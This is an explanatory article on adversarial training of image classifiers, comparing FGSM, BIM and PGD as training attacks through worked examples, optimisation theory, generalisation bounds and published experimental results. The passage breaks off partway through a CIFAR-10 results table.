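# FGSM, BIM and PGD as training attacks: why a stronger attack does not always give a more robust model

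## How FGSM, BIM and PGD work and how they are used in training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to resist small malicious changes to its input. An input with such a change is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually too slight for a person to notice. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed some on paper and viewed them through a phone app, which recognised a washing machine in the original photograph but misread the altered versions. Random noise does far less damage, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change, so the direction of a change matters more than its size.

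Adversarial training defends a network by computing adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. The procedure that computes these examples is called an attack. Of the three standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps from a random starting point. Training on a more effective attack makes the network more robust only up to a point, because of what each attack computes.

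### The loss, its gradient and the perturbation limit

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and its loss on an image measures how wrong its prediction is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

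Training a model and attacking it both use backpropagation, which can compute how the loss depends on each weight and on each pixel value. For the pixels, the result is the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

An attacker who could change anything could replace the image with a different one, so researchers set a perturbation limit, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The allowed images form a box around the original, with sides of length 2ε. Papers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so they write a limit of 8 as 8/255. This is the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, 4/255 is common. On MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, the usual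 limit is 0.3.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the pixels. Write x for the image, y for its true class, δ for the change and g for the gradient at x. Close to x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. No term depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise each one alone: set δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. That gives the whole attack in one line:

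x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full limit, ε. The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and this sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the gradient entries average only 0.0001 in size, a limit of 8 adds about 2.5 to the loss, even though each change is invisible on its own. That is enough to lower the probability of the true class from 0.9 to about 0.08.

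For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the box exactly. For a deep network it only approximates that perturbation, but the result is often still damaging. With a limit of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate of one small network to 89.4%. FGSM needs only one backpropagation, but it uses only the slope at the original image and then jumps to a corner of the box. If the slope changes along the way, the jump can overshoot.

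### Many steps: BIM and PGD

BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, recomputes the gradient after every small step:

x₀ = x
xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

α is the step size. Clipping moves any pixel that has left the box to the nearest allowed value and also keeps it between 0 and 255. They used a step size of 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives ten steps when ε = 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the box but few enough to keep the experiments practical to run.

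PGD as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it has the same update and a different beginning:

x₀ = x + u, with every entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

An attacker with enough time can also restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result. The projection step in PGD moves the input to the nearest point in the allowed set. When that set is a box, this is the same as the clipping in BIM.

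Because of this overlap, papers use the names inconsistently. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes PGD as BIM with uniform random noise at the start, but Mądry and colleagues themselves call multi-step FGSM "essentially" projected gradient descent. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lets PGD start at either the clean image or a random point. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), the pseudocode for PGD training sets the starting perturbation to zero, with a comment that it may also be random. So "PGD training" in a paper may well be training on BIM. It is still useful to distinguish the two by starting point, with BIM starting at the clean image and PGD at a random point. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-7 takes seven.

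### The three attacks on a single pixel

Suppose an image has one pixel and the limit is 8. Let the loss after a change δ be

L(δ) = 1 + 0.3δ − 0.05δ² for δ ≥ 0
L(δ) = 1 + 0.05δ for δ < 0

The clean loss, at δ = 0, is 1. As δ increases from zero, the loss rises to a peak of 1.45 at δ = 3 and then falls. The loss decreases gradually as δ goes below zero.

| Attack | Values of δ along the way | Final loss |
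|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0, 8 | 0.2 |
| BIM, step size 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 1.4 |
| PGD from −5, step size 2 | −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.45 |

At zero the slope is positive, so FGSM jumps far past the peak to 8, where the loss is 1 + 2.4 − 3.2 = 0.2. The attacked image is now easier to classify than the clean one. BIM moves to 2, where the slope is still positive, then to 4, where it is negative, and alternates between the two from then on, so more steps don't raise the loss. PGD starts at −5 and after four steps reaches 3, where it stops because the slope is zero. This is the highest loss in the box.

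PGD reached the peak here by luck, because it started from an odd number and steps of 2 took it to 3. From −4, it would have ended up alternating between 2 and 4 like BIM. BIM would also have found the peak with a step size of 1. If the limit were 2 instead of 8, FGSM would land on δ = 2, where the loss is 1.4, the highest in the smaller box. One step works as well as many when the loss is straight enough across the box. Mądry and colleagues report that in real networks, too, FGSM often finds adversarial examples close to those PGD finds when the limit is small.

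The loss has many peaks when an image has thousands of pixels. To compare them, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks were far apart but had nearly the same height. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will find much higher losses than PGD.

### The training loop and its cost

Adversarial training puts one of these attacks inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of images:

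1. Run the attack on every image, using the network's current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and update them.
4. Throw the perturbations away and take the next batch.

The attack in step 1 is the training attack. The test attack, which researchers use afterwards to measure robustness, can be different. The loop approximately solves a min-max problem, which is to find the weights that minimise the worst loss within the limit. Because the weights change after every batch, the same photograph gets a new perturbation each time it is used. Mądry and colleagues did not use restarts in training because the next pass over the data supplies a new random start. The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. For FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign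 function is zero or undefined, so the update cannot account for how the attack would respond to the new weights.

Early versions of adversarial training mixed clean and attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and the attacked loss equal weight. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked 16 of the 32 images in each ImageNet batch and gave those a lower weight of 0.3. They also drew a new perturbation limit between 0 and 16 for every image, after finding that a network trained at one fixed limit became robust only at that limit. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its attacked version, which is the form Wong and colleagues give in their pseudocode.

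Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as computing the gradient for the weights. Training with a k-step attack therefore takes k + 1 gradient computations per batch, compared with one in standard training. That makes two for FGSM, eight for PGD-7 and eleven for PGD-10. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports the same four-to-one ratio between PGD-7 and one-step training: 80 million backpropagations for PGD-7 and 20 million for one-step training from a random start.

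The ratios between measured training times are somewhat smaller. Shafahi and colleagues reported 780 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, which is 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long as standard training and PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed FGSM training at 1,996 seconds and PGD training at 6,954 seconds on the same small network. Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of the extra time by computing the gradients for the image and the weights in a single backward pass. They repeated each batch several times and made proportionally fewer passes over the data. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes.

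One-step training uses a single gradient step to create each adversarial example, as in FGSM and its variants, while multi-step training uses BIM or PGD. One-step training takes less compute, and the main reason not to use it is that it often ends in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

### What "stronger" can mean

Papers call one attack stronger than another for several unrelated reasons. For the min-max problem, the stronger attack is the one that gets closer to the highest loss reachable within a given perturbation limit. In the one-pixel example, where all three attacks have the same limit, FGSM is very weak by this measure, BIM is nearly perfect and PGD is perfect.

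The most common way to strengthen an attack is to take more steps, but the gains shrink as steps are added. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network classified 48.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD-10, 46.74% under PGD-20 and 46.31% under PGD-50. The first ten extra steps lowered its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and the next thirty by only 0.4. Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of steps, because the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are tiny.

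The steps must be large enough to cross the box. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 at a limit of 8, so a pixel can move 14 in total, nearly the box's full width of 16. Ten steps of 0.5 from the clean image would move a pixel by at most 5, and fewer, larger steps would search more of the box. But if a fixed step is too large, the attack never settles on a peak, as happens when BIM shuttles back and forth.

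Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD to deal with this. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. For the same number of steps, this makes the attack slightly stronger. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size. Replacing cross-entropy with a different loss had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.53%.

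In one-step training, the step size also affects how large the perturbations are. Wong and colleagues start FGSM at a random point in the box, take one step and clip. At a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at −5 and takes a step of 8 upwards stops at 3, inside the box. With that step size, about half the pixels end up at the edge, and the average change is 6. A step of 10 takes about five eighths of them to the edge, for an average change of just under 7, and a step of 16 takes all of them there. A longer step therefore moves the perturbations towards the corners of the box, where plain FGSM always lands. This effect is separate from any improvement in the search for high loss.

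A single random start makes the perturbations more varied but may not raise the loss. Restarting many times and keeping the best result can strengthen the attack but cannot weaken it. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while using 20 restarts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%.

Raising ε enlarges the box, so the highest reachable loss can only rise or stay the same, but the attack gets no better at finding it. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, accuracy fell by half at ε = 2, the smallest value they tried, and then hardly changed until ε reached 32. A larger ε also makes the training task harder, so attributing the result to a "stronger attack" confuses the difficulty of the task with the quality of the search.

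### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named test attack at a stated limit. The same network can have very different robust accuracies under different attacks. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD-7, had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

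Robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. The gap becomes serious with gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although nearby images still fool it. For example, suppose a network multiplies its raw class scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class can get so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network appears robust.

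AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together to catch such cases, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that compares differences between class scores, which rescaling the scores does not affect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision instead of the highest loss in the box, again with nine target classes.
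- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% under Auto-PGD with the other loss. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking. The attacks also succeed on different images. Another network's accuracy was at least 31.19% against each attack alone, but 29.35% against all four together.

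AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses it as the standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there at a limit of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. For networks trained on PGD without additional techniques, accuracy tends to be slightly lower under AutoAttack than under a long PGD run. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network scored 46.31% under PGD-50 and 44.33% under AutoAttack.

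AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* describes a network whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it again, to 7.40%. Since then, AutoAttack has printed a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks, because a random search should not beat attacks that have useful gradients.

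## What the theory says about training against the strongest attack

The argument for training on the strongest available attack starts from the min-max problem that the training loop approximately solves. Mądry and colleagues state it as

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the network's weights, and δ is any change within the perturbation limit. The average is over all the images the network might be given, and training replaces it with an average over the training set. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the minimization outside them. Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in statistics in the 1940s.

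A low value of this objective amounts to a guarantee of robustness. If the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in the box around an image is below 0.69, the network gives the true class a probability above one half at every point in the box, so no attack within the box can make it misclassify the image. An attack that misses the maximum underestimates this loss, so training comes closer to the objective that carries the guarantee as the attack comes closer to the maximum. In practice, the attack has to get near the maximum, and the weight update has to lower the loss there.

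### The restart experiment

The evidence that PGD gets near the maximum loss comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image and found local maxima with nearly the same loss and no outliers. This was true for both normally and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the box, in directions nearly at right angles. Along the line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

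"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that a network that resists PGD also resists every other "first-order adversary", meaning an attacker who uses only gradients. The paper compares this to cryptography, which promises security only against attackers with limited computing power. Isolated points of higher loss may still exist, but gradient methods would rarely find them.

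The experiment supports the conjecture only for the height of cross-entropy peaks. Croce and Hein lowered accuracy by several points by switching to a different loss.

### Danskin's theorem

To update the weights, training computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked image as if the perturbation were fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is valid.

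Let M(w) be the highest loss in the box around one image. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights for every perturbation, and that this gradient varies continuously. The slope of M in a direction h is then

M′(w; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h · ∇L(w, x + δ*, y)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one maximiser, M is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. A small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero.

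Mądry and colleagues went further and stated that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction, even when there are several maximisers. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss M rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. But where several perturbations tie, M has a kink and can rise in both directions. The simplest example is |x| at zero, which Cevher (2023) uses in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*.

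A training step on the strongest attack can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations, P and Q, tie for the highest loss on an image. Let a and b be small changes to two of the weights, and suppose that together they change the loss by 2a + b under P and by −a + b under Q. The gradient under P is (2, 1), so one gradient descent step on P with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. This lowers the loss under P by 0.5 but raises the loss under Q, and therefore the worst-case loss, by 0.1. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

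Exact ties are probably rare, but the restart experiment found many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and near ties can cause the same problem when a weight update is of ordinary size. The experiment therefore suggests that PGD comes close to the maximum, but also gives reason to doubt that training on one maximiser is enough to lower the maximum.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, DDi, that computes many maximisers and derives a true descent direction from them. On CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. On networks with the usual ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still gave better results, which they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher, a co-author, remarks that PGD's lack of a descent guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

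Networks also break the theorem's other assumptions. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues answer that these points form a set of measure zero, so training should never land on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local peaks and may stop before it reaches one. They reply that a local peak is the true maximum over some smaller part of the box, so the update makes progress there, which is a weaker claim than progress on the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and defends the method by its results. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls well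 short of the maximum, and notes that practitioners usually stop the attack early.

Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that when the attacker and the trainer of a linear classifier take turns making their best response, the process may never converge, although a robust solution exists. There are positive results under narrower conditions. Mianjy and Arora proved in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that PGD converges inside the training loop for two-layer networks if the attacker maximises a modified loss. Their guarantee for training as a whole also requires data that a linear classifier can separate.

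### The gap between the attacked loss and the worst loss

Mądry and colleagues support their case with the observation that the loss on attacked training images falls steadily during PGD training. But this is the loss that the attack reaches, and it can fall for two reasons. Let M(w) now be the highest reachable loss averaged over the training images, and A(w) the average loss the training attack reaches. No attack can exceed the maximum, so

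A(w) = M(w) − G(w), with G(w) ≥ 0

Training lowers A. It can do this by lowering M, which makes the network more robust, or by raising the gap G, which makes the attack miss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about failed attacks in general.

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, so it has no term that rewards a larger gap. It lowers the loss at the point the attack reached. If that point is a poor one, as when FGSM jumped past the peak in the one-pixel example, the loss can fall there and stay high elsewhere. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, describe label leaking as a shortcut of this kind, in which the network infers the true label from the perturbation. In results that Cevher presents for CIFAR-10, an FGSM-trained network finished training with 94.22% accuracy under FGSM and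 1.49% under PGD-10.

A stronger attack leaves less room for this, but the benefit has a ceiling. Suppose the gap never exceeds some number c at any weights that training could reach. Let w₁ be the weights that minimise the attacked loss and w₂ the weights that minimise the true worst-case loss. Then

M(w₁) ≤ A(w₁) + c ≤ A(w₂) + c ≤ M(w₂) + c

The first step uses the limit on the gap, the second uses the fact that w₁ minimises A, and the third uses the fact that A never exceeds M. So if the training attack always comes within 0.05 of the maximum, a perfect attack could improve the worst-case training loss by at most 0.05. Replacing a good attack with a slightly better one can therefore hardly change the training objective, although replacing a very poor attack with a decent one can change the outcome completely. The calculation assumes that training finds the minimum with either attack. Real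 training does not, so the two attacks may still lead it along different paths.

### Why curvature decides how weak FGSM is

For FGSM, a Taylor expansion shows what the gap depends on. Write g for the gradient with respect to the image and R for everything the straight-line approximation leaves out:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ + R(δ)

FGSM makes the middle term as large as the box allows, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Call that sum ‖g‖₁. If the loss is smooth, the size of R is at most ½Cε², where C measures curvature, that is, how quickly the slope changes across the box. The two losses then satisfy

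FGSM loss ≥ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − ½Cε²
highest loss ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½Cε²

and the gap between them is at most Cε². If the loss is a straight line across the box, C is zero and FGSM is already the strongest attack. The limit on the gap shrinks with the square of ε: for the same curvature, a gap of at most 1.6 at a limit of 8 becomes at most 0.4 at a limit of 4 and 0.1 at a limit of 2. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when the limit is small. In a ReLU network the slope changes in jumps and not smoothly, but the reasoning is similar, with the total change in slope across the box in place of C.

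Wang and Zhang use the same expansion to explain what adversarial training does to a network. To first order, the attacked loss is L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, so training should reduce both the clean loss and the gradient. They found that the squared length of the gradient on the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 395.0 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. But a network can have a small gradient at the image and still have high curvature, with a high peak in the loss a little further away. This is one form of gradient masking. FGSM measures the slope only at its starting point, so training with it cannot detect such a peak. Because C depends on the weights, an attack that is nearly perfect at the start of training can become a poor one later.

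### From training loss to test robustness

Even if training against a stronger attack lowers the worst-case loss on the training set, robust accuracy on new images improves only if several other conditions hold.

A network needs enough capacity to fit the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned to classify well under ordinary training. When capacity is too small, a stronger attack should lower clean accuracy and perhaps robust accuracy, and a larger network should help. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the smaller network and by 7.9 points in a network ten times as wide. The wider network also had higher accuracy under PGD-20, at 45.8% against 43.7%.

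The network's robustness also has to generalize to images outside the training set. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than standard learning, even for simple models of the data. Without enough data, a stronger attack should improve robust accuracy on the training images but leave it unchanged or lower on the test images. This is the pattern in robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at a perturbation limit of 8/255 than at 2/255. That comparison changes the limit, so it doesn't directly test the effect of how well the attack searches within a given limit.

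Robustness also depends on how well the training threat matches the test. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a limit of 0.3 held up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon beyond it. If the test allows changes that training did not cover, there is no particular reason to expect a more thorough search of the training box to help.

Training and testing can be mismatched even inside the same box, because the training attack maximises cross-entropy while the test counts errors. Cevher gives an example with four classes. One perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class with 0.51, so the network makes an error at a loss of 0.71. Another leaves the true class with 0.26 and the others with 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the loss rises to 1.35 but the network is still right. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the second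 perturbation, although it doesn't cause an error.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore give the attacker and the trainer different goals. For each wrong class, the attacker tries to raise its score as far above the true class's score as possible, then keeps the attempt with the largest margin. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy. In Cevher's figures, a network trained this way with ten attack steps reached 45.67% accuracy under PGD-10 at its best point and 45.39% at the end of training. Ordinary PGD-10 training gave 46.74% and 39.90%. Changing the attack's objective removed nearly all of the decline after the peak but did not raise the peak itself.

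### What generalisation bounds say about attack steps

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Much of the recent theory of adversarial training derives such bounds from stability, meaning how little the loss on any image changes when one training image is replaced and the network is trained again. If that change, averaged over the randomness of training, is never more than s, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most s.

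Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, identified why attacks make training less stable. Two networks with almost the same weights can have their worst perturbations on opposite sides of the allowed set, up to 2ε apart. Their weight updates can then differ noticeably however similar the networks are, and the differences add up. For a loss that is convex in the weights, this gives

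generalisation gap ≤ K · (2Bε + 2K/N) · S

K is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the weights, B is the fastest rate at which the weight gradient changes with the image, N is the number of training images, and S is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. More data shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, which is absent from standard training. Both are multiplied by S, which grows with every update, so further training should eventually do more harm than good. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explains robust overfitting and why early stopping helps. In the same setting, weight averaging halves the bound. When Xiao and colleagues trained at limits from 2 to 10 with a constant learning rate, test robustness did decline faster at the larger limits. Deep networks are not convex in their weights, but the paper's bound for the non-convex case has a similar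 form.

This formula does not include the number of attack steps. To allow for imperfect attacks, Xiao and colleagues replace ε with ε + Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between the perturbation the attack finds and the best one. A weaker attack therefore has a worse bound, but Δ is at most 2ε, so the term can at most triple. *PRBench* (2025) keeps this structure and uses the same weakened form of smoothness in its stability analysis. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the approach to several agents that train together. Its bound also depends on ε and the accumulated learning rates.

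Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, reach a conclusion that favours weaker attacks. They build on *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), which found that for some min-max problems the solution should generalise better if both sides update together than if the inner problem is solved fully each time. For T weight updates on N images, with a learning rate that shrinks over time, their bounds on the gap grow as follows:

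exact inner maximisation: (T/N)^p
one gradient step from a random start: T^q / N

The exponents p and q both lie between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of passes over the data, T is proportional to N, so the first bound stays constant as N grows, while the second shrinks towards zero. The bounds differ because a single gradient step changes only slightly when the weights do, whereas the exact maximiser can jump from one peak to another.

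This result assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, whereas FGSM takes the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry that crosses zero can send a pixel from one side of the box to the other. It also assumes that the gradient never gets too small, and the smaller its minimum, the closer q is to 1 and the weaker the advantage. Both results are upper bounds, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. One upper bound can be lower than another even when the true gap it bounds is larger, so the disagreement with Xiao and colleagues is not a contradiction.

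Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap after 200 passes over CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The simultaneous method in the table, devised by Shafahi and colleagues, updates the image and the weights in the same backward pass.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| PGD-7 | 94.8% | 42.9% | 51.9 |
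| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| Simultaneous, 4 repeats | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Simultaneous, 8 repeats | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |

One-step training had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than PGD training, as the theory suggests, but it was less robust on test images because it had fitted the training images less well. Going from seven steps to ten raised test accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 on CIFAR-100. The simultaneous method trained with a weaker attack and gave the best test results. Its advantage persisted under the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. But the method also changes how the weight updates and attack steps interleave, so the improvement may not come from the weaker attack. The PGD networks had also trained long enough for robust overfitting to set in, and stopping them earlier would probably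 have narrowed the difference.

One older bound does contain the number of steps. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, derived bounds for one-step and multi-step attacks on networks with smooth activations. Apart from a logarithm, the number of steps r enters through the sum

1 + m + m² + … + m^(r−1)

where m grows with the step size and with the curvature of the loss, and shrinks as the smallest gradient gets larger. If m is 0.5, the sum never exceeds 2, however many steps the attack takes. If m is 1.5, it reaches 113 after ten steps. On this account extra steps cost little in generalisation when the loss is nearly straight, which is also when they add least to the attack.

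That dependence may come from the method of proof. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method based on the statistics of the weights, compares a bound that has an attack-specific term with a newer one that doesn't, and adopts the newer one because it is tighter. The newer bound depends on the perturbation limit, the size of the weights and the amount of data. It is the same for PGD-7 and PGD-100, so under this bound the two can differ only in how well each network fits its attacked training images.

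## Experiments that change only the training attack

The most direct test of these arguments is to train several networks at the same perturbation limit, each on a different attack. If the arguments are right, replacing a very weak attack with a decent one should make the network much more robust, and strengthening the attack further should help little. The first large experiment of this kind, in 2016, seemed to show that multi-step training does not work at all.

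### One-step and iterative training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Their main training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, instead of one step away from the true class. They preferred this variant because training with standard FGSM caused label leaking.

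They then tested the network with the same one-step attack and with an iterative version, which repeats the step towards the least likely class with a step size of 1. The table shows the network's accuracy after ordinary training and after one-step adversarial training.

| Perturbation limit | One-step attack, ordinary training | One-step attack, adversarial training | Iterative attack, ordinary training | Iterative attack, adversarial training |
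|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training protected the network almost completely against the one-step attack, with accuracy close to the clean accuracy of 77.6%, but hardly at all against the iterative attack. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under BIM, which moves the input away from the true class, scoring 23.5% against 26.4% at a perturbation limit of 8.

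The direction of the training perturbations still mattered. When Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel up or down at random during training instead of following the gradient, the network scored 35.0% under FGSM at a limit of 8, slightly less than the 37.9% scored by a network trained without perturbations.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on the iterative attack, but the networks did not become robust, and their clean accuracy dropped considerably. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might take a much larger network. They had some evidence that size matters. When they varied the number of filters in every layer from half to twice the usual number, the larger adversarially trained networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy to one-step attacks, and the largest lost almost none. The trend was less regular against iterative attacks, and no network came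 close to its clean accuracy under them.

### FGSM against PGD at different network sizes

Within a year, Mądry and colleagues found that multi-step training does work, at least on smaller images. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its width until it was sixteen times as wide. At each size, they trained one network on clean images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples.

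The FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain this by the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces, which a network can learn to handle without learning to handle others. With PGD training, only the smallest networks collapsed to predicting a single class, and larger ones learned to classify both clean and attacked digits.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) later ran the same comparison on MNIST with a four-layer network. Their FGSM-trained network scored 98.1% under FGSM and 13.0% under PGD-10. Their PGD-trained network scored 95.5% under FGSM and 93.1% under PGD-10.

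On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. The last column gives each network's loss on its training images, which were either attacked or clean.

| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
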